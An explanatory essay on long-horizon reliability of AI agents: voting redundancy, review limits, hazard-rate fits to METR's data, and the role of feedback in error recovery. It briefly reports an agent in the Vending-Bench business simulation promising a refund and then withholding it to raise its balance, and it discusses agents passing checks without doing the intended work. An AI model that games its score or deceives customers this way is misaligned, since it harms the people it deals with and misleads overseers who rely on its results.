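Nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been about 94% accurate, but the actual accuracy was 72%.

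A majority vote did little or no better than the best single model in Kohli's three tests, or in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of 15 models:

| Test | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% |

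The comparison somewhat favours the single model, because nobody knows for certain in advance which model will do best. On the law questions, at least one model was right 98.4% of the time, but the vote could not reliably pick out the right answer because the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

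Redundancy can still help somewhat when errors are partly shared. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested an old engineering method in which several teams write the same program separately and the finished programs vote on each output. It used 23 models and three programming languages, and found that failures clustered in a few recurring kinds of bug. Groups of three programs were still more reliable on average than single programs.

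The contrast with the Hanoi result probably comes from the kind of error. Misreading a list of disks is usually a random slip that another attempt is likely to avoid, but a model that misunderstands a legal rule makes a stable error, repeating it on every attempt. If Li's error depth hypothesis is right, stronger models make mostly stable errors, which voting is least able to remove.

### When more votes stop helping

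Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, calculates how far voting can reduce errors when voters share them. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If shared errors never push accuracy below one half, adding voters still reduces the chance of a wrong majority, but more slowly. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which uses the votes of 28 language models, also finds that correlated errors leave even large committees with some chance of error.

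A few bad steps can therefore limit an otherwise reliable agent. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time on most steps, but only 40% of the time on one step in a thousand. Without voting, its 50% horizon is 65 steps. Voting until one of two answers leads by three votes raises the horizon to about 900 steps. Requiring a larger lead then shortens it towards 693, because more voting makes the wrong answer more likely to win on the rare hard steps. This limit is not visible in the model's average accuracy, which is almost 99%.

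### Errors that no review catches

Reviewing finished work has a similar limit. Let b be the share of errors that no review can catch, and d the chance that a single review catches and repairs any other error. Suppose also that reviews never spoil correct work. After m reviews, the chance that a step leaves an unrepaired error is

ε · (b + (1 − b)(1 − d)^m)

With ε at 1%, b at 5% and d at 70%, this gives

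| Reviews | Share of errors left | 50% horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 69 |
| 1 | 33.5% | 207 |
| 2 | 13.6% | 511 |
| 3 | 7.6% | 916 |
| 5 | 5.2% | 1,325 |
| Unlimited | 5% | 1,386 |

The first review triples the horizon, but reviews after the fifth add almost nothing. With better reviewers, the horizon reaches its ceiling after fewer reviews, but the ceiling stays the same. Halving b doubles the ceiling. In the free-repair model, b limits the recovery rate to at most 95% here.

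Kohli's results allow a rough estimate of b for a panel of different models. All nine judges got the same 5.1% of items wrong, and the average judge got 32% wrong, so about 16% of an average judge's errors were on items that the other eight also got wrong. With b at 16%, the ceiling in this example falls to about 430 steps. This estimate of b may be too high for ordinary agent work, because Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" were matters of opinion.

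The formula also overstates how many errors repeated reviews catch, because it gives each review an independent 70% chance of catching an error. Aksu proves that no series of checks using the same evidence can do better than the best single judgment based on that evidence. If three agents review a migrated database by looking for impossible dates, all three will accept 4 March, even if the correct date is 3 April. A fourth agent would help only if it looked at different evidence, such as the original records.

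### Irreversible actions and shared goals

Redundancy works best if the system can discard wrong answers before they have any effect. In the Hanoi experiment, a losing vote was only text, so the system could discard it harmlessly. Voting cannot reverse an action such as deleting a database, but several copies of an agent can vote on whether to delete it before any of them acts.

Such votes can greatly reduce random errors. In the earlier migration example, errors on irreversible steps limited the agent's horizon to about 6,900 steps. If copies of the agent voted on each irreversible step until one answer led by three, and their errors were independent, the horizon would rise to about 67 million steps. If the copies shared 5% of those errors, the horizon could not exceed about 139,000 steps. That is still a twentyfold gain, but almost all remaining risk would come from the shared errors.

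Redundancy also cannot correct a flawed plan that every copy follows. The strategy in the Hanoi prompt works only for an even number of disks. With 21 disks, the same instructions would lead to 2,097,151 legal moves and leave the whole stack on the wrong peg, even if every vote were unanimous and correct according to the prompt. Von Neumann's design has the same limit, since it protects a circuit from faulty components but not from a mistake in the circuit diagram.

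Copies of an agent can also share a wrong goal. Suppose a company asks an agent to leave "inactive" customers out of its new database, meaning those who have closed their accounts. Every copy might take the word to mean anyone who has bought nothing for a year. Models from several developers would help only if some of them interpreted the word differently. If training has given a model an aim that its users did not intend, all of its copies will have that aim, and their agreement will make the result look more trustworthy than it is.

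### Whether some error always remains

A common objection to forecasts of unlimited horizons is that no error correction is perfect. If every step carries at least a fixed chance u of an unrecoverable error, then by the no-repair formula the 50% horizon is at most about 0.69/u steps, however small u is.

The algebra is right, but it requires a fixed minimum risk per step. If the risk keeps shrinking, it can add up to a finite total without ever reaching zero. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on every step, there are only two possible answers, and errors are independent. The agent accepts an answer only when it leads by four votes on the first eight steps, and the required lead rises by two at steps 9, 81, 729 and every later power of nine. The chances of accepting a wrong answer then add up to at most 1 in 729 over infinitely many steps. This agent would have an infinite horizon,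 even though it could fail at any step.

Real agents are unlikely to meet those conditions. Extra votes do not reduce the risk from shared blind spots, mistaken goals or events outside the agent's control, and these risks need not shrink as a task goes on. The objection is therefore probably correct for any agent that relies on redundancy alone.

The usual reply is that a finite horizon may still be longer than any task people would set. Von Neumann treated reliability this way. He calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes could run for an average of eight hours between errors if a bundle of 14,000 wires replaced each wire. Making the bundles 25% larger would make that average about 1,600 times longer, or almost a year and a half. For the human nervous system, he set a target of 10,000 years between serious errors because that is long compared with a human life.

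The longer the task, the lower the remaining risk must be. If one step corresponds to a minute of human work, a working year of 2,000 hours is 120,000 steps. An agent with a 50% horizon of one year could make at most about one unrecoverable error per 173,000 steps. For a 40-year career, the limit is about one in seven million. The agent in the review example makes one unrecoverable error per 2,000 steps even after unlimited reviews, so its horizon cannot exceed about 23 hours of human work. If it still got 1% of its steps wrong, reviews would have to catch all but about one in 1,700 of its errors for it to reach a one-year horizon.

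## What success rates on longer tasks reveal about recovery

The models of repair and redundancy start with an error rate and calculate how often an agent would complete a task of a given length. Several researchers have instead started with the success rates that METR measured on tasks of different lengths, and tried to infer from how those rates fall as tasks get longer whether agents recover from their mistakes.

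### Hazard rates and survival curves

The method comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or machines run. A survival curve, S(t), gives the share still alive or running at time t. The hazard rate is the chance that one of these survivors fails in the next unit of time. Suppose that out of 100 machines, 20 fail in the first hour and 16 in the second. The hazard is 20% in both hours, because only 80 machines were still running when the second began.

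Adding up the hazard over many short intervals gives the total hazard, Λ(t), and the survival curve follows from it:

S(t) = e^(−Λ(t))

Survival falls to 50% when the total hazard reaches ln 2, or about 0.69. In the no-repair formula, each step adds about ε to the total, so the horizon is about 0.69/ε steps.

For AI agents, t is the time a person takes to complete the task. METR scores an attempt only at the end, so its results don't show when a failed attempt went wrong. Researchers instead treat the success rate on two-hour tasks as the share of attempts that would survive the first two hours of a longer task. Most disputes about these curves come from this substitution.

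### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate. The 50% horizon, H, is then the agent's half-life:

S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

In the model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes 70% of one-hour tasks would complete 49% of two-hour tasks and 24% of four-hour tasks. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is 32% as long as the 50% horizon. METR had estimated these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

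Ord drew constant-hazard curves over METR's charts for six agents. He judged, without a formal test, that these curves fit about as well as METR's logistic curves, even though they have one adjustable parameter instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one subtask fails the whole task, and that current agents are "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes".

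A constant hazard doesn't establish that last point. In the free-repair model, an agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong and repairs 90% of its errors has a constant hazard and a horizon of 693 steps. So does an agent that gets 0.1% wrong and repairs none, and their survival curves are almost exactly the same. A constant hazard is evidence only against the kind of recovery the argument's fourth premise requires, which is so good that extra length adds almost no risk.

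The constant-hazard model did not fit the people METR timed. They succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, so under a constant hazard they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, but also that the curve might look this way because it combined people of different abilities. The human data are also weaker because, as METR (2026) noted in January, people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task.

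Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the web version of Ord's paper, adds that for a survival curve of any shape, if the hazard falls by the same factor at every length, then the 50%, 80% and all other horizons grow by that factor. The reverse also holds. METR found doubling times of 212 days for the 50% horizon and 213 days for the 80% horizon, so newer agents seemed to have a lower hazard at every length but a curve of the same shape.

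### Evidence that the hazard falls with length

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change with length:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/H)^k)

If the shape parameter k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula becomes Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rises with length, as it does with age for a car part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls with length. At a k of 0.6, each doubling of length cuts the hazard by 24%.

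Hamilton found a k below 1 for every AI model and for humans, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Newer and more capable models had a lower hazard overall, but their k was no lower. In an update on 3 February, GPT-5 and Claude Opus matched humans on the overall scale of the hazard but had a higher k. Hamilton suggested that, if the Weibull curve is right, people are better than the models at correcting errors.

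The next day, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with a second adjustable number always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it extends.

The value of k makes a large difference far from the 50% horizon. The table compares agents with the same 50% horizon:

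| Shape (k) | Success at a tenth of the 50% horizon | Success at ten times the 50% horizon | 99% horizon if the 50% horizon is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 0.1% | 10 minutes |
| 0.9 | 92% | 0.4% | 7 minutes |
| 0.6 | 84% | 6% | 37 seconds |
| 0.37 | 74% | 20% | half a second |

A low k therefore raises the success rate on very long tasks but lowers it on short ones. This is a reason to doubt that k measures recovery, because an agent that repairs its mistakes better should not fail more often on short tasks.

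Claude Opus 4.5's estimated k was similar to that of other AI models, which puzzled Ord. He had expected it to be close to the human value, because the model's 50% horizon was excellent while its 80% horizon was only average. He thought the reason might be noise, since there is little data on any one model.

### Weibull or logistic

METR's logistic curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve. Hamilton compared the two on 14 AI models, and each curve fit better for seven of them. In March, METR (2026) tested a range of curves by leaving one family of similar tasks out of the data, fitting each curve to the rest, and predicting the results on the omitted family. The Weibull curve and most versions of the logistic curve did similarly well, and a logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model did best.

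The choice between them hardly affects the finding that the hazard falls. METR's logistic curve also implies a falling hazard whenever its steepness, β, is at most 1, as it already was in many of METR's fits from 2025. If β is exactly 1, the hazard at length t is 1/(h + t), where h is the 50% horizon, so at t = h it is half its starting value.

The choice of curve matters a lot at very high success rates. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve. METR estimated that measuring 99% horizons directly would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, more than it had in its whole suite.

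A few failures on very easy tasks can also change the slope. As an experiment, METR counted every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours, because the fitted curve could stay high for longer and then drop more steeply. An agent that occasionally misreads a simple instruction will therefore seem to have a high hazard at first and a lower one later, regardless of how well it recovers from errors in long tasks.

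### A mixture of easy and hard tasks

The hazard can appear to fall even if it stays constant during each task. Suppose an agent never corrects its errors and attempts equal numbers of hard and easy tasks. Its half-life is one hour on the hard tasks and 16 hours on the easy ones.

| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 96% | 73% |
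| 3 hours | 13% | 88% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% |
| 16 hours | practically zero | 50% | 25% |
| 30 hours | practically zero | 27% | 14% |

The agent has a 50% horizon of about three hours. If its overall hazard were constant, it would complete 0.1% of 30-hour tasks instead of 14%. On the combined curve, its chance of failing falls from 27% in the first hour to 4.5% in the ninth, because almost all attempts at hard tasks have failed by then and nearly all the remaining attempts are at easy tasks. A Weibull curve that matched the success rates at 18 minutes and 30 hours would have a k of 0.64, which is within Hamilton's range for leading models even though this agent never recovers from an error.

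Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that every Weibull curve with a k of at most 1, and every logistic curve with a β of at most 1, is exactly what some mixture of constant-hazard tasks would produce. A suitable mixture can even produce the same curves if the hazard rises during every task. More precise measurements of success at each length would not distinguish between these explanations, because they all predict the same curve.

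Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. Unusually hard tasks lower the success rate at short lengths and unusually easy ones raise it at long lengths, which makes the curve of success rate against task length shallower. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about 21 minutes on tasks of typical difficulty for their length, but less than a minute on tasks picked at random. The 50% horizon was the same for both. Moss probably overstates the effect, because the analysis treats METR's task lengths as exact.

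Errors in those lengths flatten the curve too. METR estimates that about 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length. Suppose an agent with a half-life of four hours attempts tasks listed at 24 hours. It should complete 1.6% of them. But if half of the tasks really take eight hours and the other half take 72, it will complete 12.5%. Someone who trusted the listed lengths would wrongly conclude that the agent's hazard had fallen.

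### How well human time tracks difficulty for AI

A survival curve also requires longer tasks to be harder for AI in a regular way. Nguyen and Fithian examined this in October 2026 with item-response theory, which exam boards use to estimate how hard each question is from which students get it right. They treated METR's tasks as the questions and the AI systems as the students. The time humans take on a task predicted its difficulty well overall, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty stayed roughly flat. Allowing for that flat stretch improved predictions for unseen tasks on all 12 of the study's measures.

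The flat stretch more likely reflects which tasks METR happened to include at those lengths than how agents behave. On a survival curve, it would mean that an agent that gets through the first two minutes rarely fails until the half-hour mark, when failures become more common again, and that is unlikely. k can therefore depend on the choice of tasks as well as on what agents do. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same pattern, so a k measured on today's tasks may not hold for tasks that take weeks.

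The link between task length and difficulty is weaker outside software. In *OSWorld 2.0*, the test of everyday computer work, 76% of the tasks that take people more than two hours were hard for agents, but so were 44% of those that take less than half an hour. Agents have trouble with seeing and clicking even in short tasks. In a survival curve, this would appear as a high early hazard, which would lower k, again for a reason unrelated to recovery.

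### Repeated runs of the same task

Researchers can partly separate the effects of differences between tasks from those of changes in hazard by running the same task more than once. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, successes and failures would be spread fairly evenly across them. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if success depended only on the agent and the task's length. Differences between tasks therefore explain much of the variation, which must be true for the mixture objection to hold.

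Zhao turns this pattern into a test. If a task of length t has a constant hazard z, one run succeeds with probability e^(−zt), and two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−2zt), the same as one run of a task twice as long with the same hazard. If two-hour and four-hour tasks have the same mixture of hazards, the share of two-hour tasks on which both runs succeed should therefore equal the success rate on four-hour tasks. In the example with half-lives of 1 and 16 hours, both figures are 45%.

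The matching tasks are more than twice as long if the hazard falls during a task, and less than twice as long if it rises. If the hazard within each task is Weibull, the ratio of their lengths is 2^(1/k), where k now describes individual tasks rather than the combined curve.

None of Zhao's main analyses of METR's data showed any sign of a falling hazard. For Claude Opus 4.6, the matching tasks were only about 1.4 times as long, which gives a k of about 1.9 and suggests a rising hazard. Nine of the ten leading AI models in METR's newer data had a k significantly above 1, but none did when Zhao used only tasks whose lengths came from human timings. Runs launched together could also share a fault, such as a server problem, which would make their results agree more often and raise the estimate of k. The evidence against a falling hazard within tasks is therefore weak, but there is no good evidence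 for one either.

These results can be read as a change during a task only if we also assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption on chains of arithmetic. Each step multiplied the previous result by a number from one list and added a number from another. The 24-step chains were the first halves of the 48-step chains. The small thinking model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains of each length, eight times each. It got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the task stopped there, but in 72% when the task went on to step 48.

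In a follow-up experiment, most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which made the model more likely to make a mistake even in the first half of the task. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had an even larger drop of 31 percentage points when the chains grew from 48 to 96 steps. If METR's longer tasks also start with more material to read, such as a larger body of code, k will look higher than it is within a task.

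Benchmarks could measure the hazard within a task more directly by recording whether each run is still on track at fixed checkpoints, and by including longer tasks that begin the same way as shorter ones. Even then, a falling hazard would not prove that agents recover well. If an agent's main risk is misunderstanding the instructions, its hazard would be high at the start and low afterwards, even if it never repaired an error. The hazard could also rise for an agent that repairs most of its errors, if the later steps were harder.

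### Why a falling hazard still leaves a finite horizon

Suppose the falling hazard is real and does come from recovery. Agents would still have finite horizons. The total hazard of a Weibull curve is

Λ(t) = ln 2 · (t/H)^k

This total hazard grows without limit for any k above zero, so success always falls towards zero as tasks get longer. A lower k only delays the fall. Success drops to 1% at about 7 times the 50% horizon if k is 1, 23 times if k is 0.6 and 167 times if k is 0.37. The total hazard of METR's logistic curve grows more slowly on very long tasks, but it also has no limit.

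The 50% horizon is infinite only if the total hazard levels off below ln 2, or about 0.69. If the first hour of a task adds 0.3 to the total and each later hour adds half as much as the one before, the total approaches 0.6, and the agent's success rate never falls below about 55%, however long the task. If the first hour adds 0.4 instead, the total passes ln 2 just before the end of the third hour, so the horizon is slightly less than three hours. An infinite horizon therefore requires the risk to start low enough as well as fade quickly.

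The progress-and-setback model meets both conditions when the chance of progress is high enough, because an agent that has built up a lead becomes less and less likely to lose it all. METR's data cannot show whether any real agent's total hazard would level off, because the suite behind these analyses had no tasks longer than 30 hours. Any agent with a measured 50% horizon has already passed the limit of ln 2. Newer models seem to have lowered the hazard by the same factor at every task length. This lengthens the horizon, but a total hazard that grows without limit will still do so after it is scaled down.

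## Why recovery depends on feedback

METR's success rates combine many kinds of task, and an agent may repair nearly all its errors on one kind and few on another, partly because errors are easier to notice in some tasks than in others. In the database migration, for example, the swapped dates were not obvious in the way a crash would have been.

Ryan Greenblatt's claim that error recovery allows an infinite horizon applied only to software work that is easy to check. On such work, Greenblatt argues, agents can keep finding and fixing their mistakes, so their horizons are already growing superexponentially.

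### Software tasks that are easy to check

Greenblatt's early 2026 essay for Redwood Research defines an "ES" task as a software engineering task that is easy and cheap to verify. An "ESNI" task is an ES task that also needs little ideation, so the agent can complete it without ideas that aren't already on the internet. Writing a replacement for an existing program is a good example, because the agent can run both programs on the same input and compare the results. Speeding up a full-scale AI training run doesn't qualify, because testing each change requires an expensive experiment.

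On an ESNI task, the agent first writes a test suite. It then changes its program, runs the tests, looks at what failed and tries again until its budget runs out. A bad decision is rarely critical, because later tests expose it. Several agents can write separate test suites, so a mistake in one suite need not ruin the project.

Once agents can spot and repair their own mistakes, a longer project mostly means repeating that process more times. Greenblatt infers that beyond some level of ability, each doubling of the task length they can handle is easier to achieve than the one before. Agents should reach that level sooner on ESNI tasks than on others because mistakes in ESNI tasks are easier to spot and repair.

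As of 1 March 2026, Greenblatt estimated that public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on ESNI tasks, given good supporting software and a budget close to what a person would cost. That was about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. Greenblatt had expected a factor of four and now considered a factor of well over 100 plausible. For the end of 2026, Greenblatt forecast a 50% horizon of years to decades, but a 90% horizon of hours or days.

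Those two forecasts imply an unusually flat curve. If the 50% horizon were five working years (10,000 hours) and the 90% horizon 20 hours, the steepness β in METR's formula would be about 0.35, compared with 0.8 to 1 for the models that Kwa and colleagues measured. Greenblatt attributes most failures to differences between tasks rather than to chance on a given task. If so, a 50% horizon of years would mean that agents can do about half of the projects of that size and would usually fail at the rest however often they tried.

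The evidence that growth is superexponential is weaker than the evidence that the horizon is long. Greenblatt gives no series of measured ESNI horizons from which to calculate doubling times. A twentyfold gap at one date could also come from steady growth that started earlier or ran at a faster constant rate.

### What the largest projects produced

Greenblatt gave AI agents two easily checked software projects that would take an estimated 3 to 30 person-years each. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One program equaled or nearly beat a large closed-source product in some respects, but fell short in others and had bugs and missing features. The other looked impressive but was mostly worse than the best open-source program of its type. Both had low-quality code.

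These are cases of large but partial progress, since even a full year of useful work is only a third of a three-year project. Greenblatt also did not disclose what the projects were, so nobody else can check the estimates.

Greenblatt spent one or two hours writing the agents initial guidance on goals, metrics and infrastructure, and later had to remind them of their priorities and tell them to clean up their code and keep going, because they tended to treat the work as finished before attempting any difficult improvement. Recoveries that depended on these reminders don't count towards the agents' own recovery rate. A similar qualification applies to Google's announcement that a few dozen agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900, because the prompt ran to many thousands of lines.

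Good feedback was not enough when a task needed better ideas. On a hard but easy-to-check AI research task, Greenblatt's agents made between a few days' and slightly more than a week's progress. They spent most of their time making small adjustments to an already well-optimized system, and much of the rest waiting for experiments to finish.

Cotra points to other large projects, including a web browser, a C compiler and a port of a big computer game, and thinks that agents already have horizons of more than a hundred hours on extremely well-specified software tasks. But Cotra suggests that a project of many months may be a bundle of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, finishing the project requires less recovery than a single task of the same length would, because an error in one part need not spread to the others. The parts still have to fit together, and Cotra estimates that dividing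 a six-month project into parts that people could complete without seeing the whole might itself take two months.

### How an external check helps

An external check can help with every part of recovery. A failing test detects an error, and knowing which test failed narrows down the cause. Running the whole suite again verifies the repair and exposes anything the repair broke. When every test passes, the agent has a reason to stop.

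The check also lets the agent try again after a failed repair, which can matter more than any gain in skill. The earlier agent, with a recovery rate, r, of 59%, succeeds at each of the five parts of recovery 90% of the time. If a test suite raises detection, verification and completion judgment to 99% and leaves localization and repair at 90%, r rises to 79% with one attempt at each error and to 96% with three independent attempts at finding and fixing the cause. For an agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong, raising r from 59% to 96% increases the 50% horizon in the free-repair model from about 170 steps to 1,900, even though the agent is no better at diagnosing or fixing a bug on any single attempt.

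Finally, the check limits how far an error spreads. An agent that tests its program after every change only has to search that change for a new bug, and it can return to the previous version if it can't find the cause. Without tests, it may write hundreds more lines that depend on the bug, and then fixing the original line is no longer enough to fix the program.

The C compiler that Greenblatt and Cotra both mention shows how a more informative check can help. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude write the compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. The copies made good progress while they had hundreds of separate tests to work on. Compiling the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, was instead one enormous test, and every copy ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' work.

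Carlini then compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel failed to run, the fault lay in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and the agents could narrow it down further. Different agents could then find and fix different bugs at the same time. The model had not changed, but the new check helped the agents locate errors as well as detect them.

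### Feedback that is late, costly, noisy or gameable

An agent loses more work to each error when feedback comes late. The agent in the earlier example, which tested its work every 50 steps and returned to its last good snapshot after a failed test, did about 1.7 times the planned work. Testing only every 200 steps would raise that to about 7.5 times. In some jobs the delay is much longer, as when a researcher picks a direction and learns only months later whether it was worth pursuing.

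Slow or expensive feedback limits how many attempts an agent can make. In two weeks, an agent can run a five-minute test about 4,000 times, but it can complete only seven two-day training runs. With so few runs, it has to choose its experiments well, which takes judgment that matters less when it can test often. Greenblatt considers this a main reason why success on ESNI tasks speeds up AI research less than one might expect, since most of that research requires expensive experiments or considerable judgment.

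Noisy feedback makes correct work look wrong. If a suite has 1,000 tests and each fails at random once in a thousand runs, a correct program passes the whole suite only 37% of the time. An agent that takes every failure seriously will look for bugs that don't exist and may damage working code, but if it learns to ignore failures, it will miss real bugs.

A check can also accept bad work, either because it doesn't cover some errors or because the agent finds a way to pass without doing what the user wanted. Let a be the chance that an attempt is right and g the chance that a wrong attempt passes. If right attempts always pass and the agent keeps trying until something does, the share of accepted results that are wrong is

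(1 − a) · g / (a + (1 − a) · g)

| Chance that an attempt is right (a) | Accepted results that are wrong, if g is 2% | Accepted results that are wrong, if g is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 15% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 66% | 1% |

The same test suite can therefore be reliable for easy tasks and misleading for hard ones. When right answers are rare, the agent makes many wrong attempts before finding one, and any of them might pass the tests by mistake. This is why Carlini warned that the check has to be nearly perfect, or Claude will solve the wrong problem. The low code quality in Greenblatt's projects may be a mild example, since a program can pass every test of what it does and still be badly organized.

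### Proof checkers as the limiting case

Formal proof checking comes closest to ideal feedback. In a language such as Lean, a proof is a computer program, and the checker accepts it only if every inference follows from the axioms, the definitions and what has already been proved. Checking a line takes little effort compared with inventing it, the result doesn't vary from run to run, and the checker shows where a rejected proof fails. The chance that a wrong proof passes, g, is close to zero.

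In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Without any checking, a writer would have to average less than one error in about 25 million lines to have an even chance of getting a proof of the original length right. With a checker, errors take time to fix but cannot remain in the finished proof. Claude could delete or rewrite large parts of the proof and use the checker to see whether the result was still valid.

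Even here, a checker cannot verify that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, so people still have to read the definitions and the theorem. It also doesn't supply the idea for a proof. An agent that lacks the idea could detect every error in its attempts and still fail indefinitely.

### Work that depends on judgment

METR's November 2026 results differed sharply for work without such checks. On tasks with clear scoring, the length of task that models could complete kept growing fast. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Kinniment and colleagues also included tasks that call for judgment, and on these the models did worse than people.

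In one exercise, models designed evaluations for METR, and none of the designs proved useful. The designer can't run a test to check whether an evaluation measures something useful. This becomes clear only when experienced people examine the evaluation or try it on several models. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

Models have nonetheless improved at this work. According to Newsroom America, METR rated models "clearly below the bar" on evaluation design a year earlier, while newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar". METR cannot yet measure the rate of improvement because the new suite has few judgment tasks and its human completion times are mostly estimates. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, said such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

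Neither exercise isolates recovery. A model could design a poor evaluation because it made a mistake and failed to notice, or because it never had a good idea. The results fit the view that weak feedback holds agents back, but also the simpler view that judgment is harder for current models.

### Running a business

Vending-Bench, a test that the company Andon Labs introduced in 2025, can be used to study recovery over a long run. An agent starts with $500 and manages a simulated vending machine. It orders goods by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. Each decision is simple, but a full run uses more than 20 million tokens. The agent can see its sales and bank balance, but these don't show which of its decisions was a mistake.

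In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished five runs with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for a person who tried the test once. Yet its worst run ended with less than the starting $500, and every model had runs that went badly wrong. Typically, an agent forgot an order or wrongly assumed that one had arrived, then drifted into long exchanges that had little to do with the business. Agents rarely recovered after this. The breakdowns did not coincide with the model's context filling up, so running out of memory was probably not the cause.

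Andon Labs later released a harder version that covers a simulated year, with dishonest suppliers and customers who want refunds. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 ended that year with an average of about $8,000, well below the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy would earn. The two versions are too different to compare profits directly, but staying profitable for a year requires a stability that the early agents often lacked.

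The same test shows how an agent can game a business's feedback. Andon Labs had told Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximize its final balance. The model promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it, which left it with a higher balance. The score did not count the broken promise as an error.

### Ordinary work inside AI companies

Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described agents that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still decided which ideas and results to pursue.

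Two months later, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to verify. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). In METR's tests, by contrast, the best models succeed half the time on tasks that take about a week.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons on real work with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, both at an 80% success rate. The real-work horizons were about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The extrapolated horizons were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Greenblatt had earlier estimated that the 50% horizon differed by a factor of only two or three between METR's tasks and a random selection of tasks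 inside AI companies.

Weak feedback probably explains only part of this gap. Employees may give agents vague instructions, rely on knowledge the agents lack or ask for impossible things. Naam discusses this objection. Comparing horizons at 80% also gives a lot of weight to failures on short tasks.

Feedback can only partly explain why agents at OpenAI did better at some kinds of work than others. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, which produce steady measurements, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the process of running a trained model. Inference code can also be tested for speed and accuracy, so those tasks were probably difficult for other reasons, such as the number of parts that had to work together.

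### Separate thresholds for separate kinds of work

If recovery depends this much on feedback, an agent's recovery rate varies with the kind of work. Agents would then reach a recovery threshold at different times for different kinds of work, starting with those where errors are easiest to see.

| Kind of work | How an error comes to light | Results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The checker rejects the faulty inference | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
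| Well-specified software | A test fails, if one covers the error | Months of useful work on very large projects |
| Running a simulated business | Sales or the balance fall, often days later | Steady profits, far below those of a good strategy |
| Designing AI evaluations | Experts examine the design | No design that METR's staff found useful |

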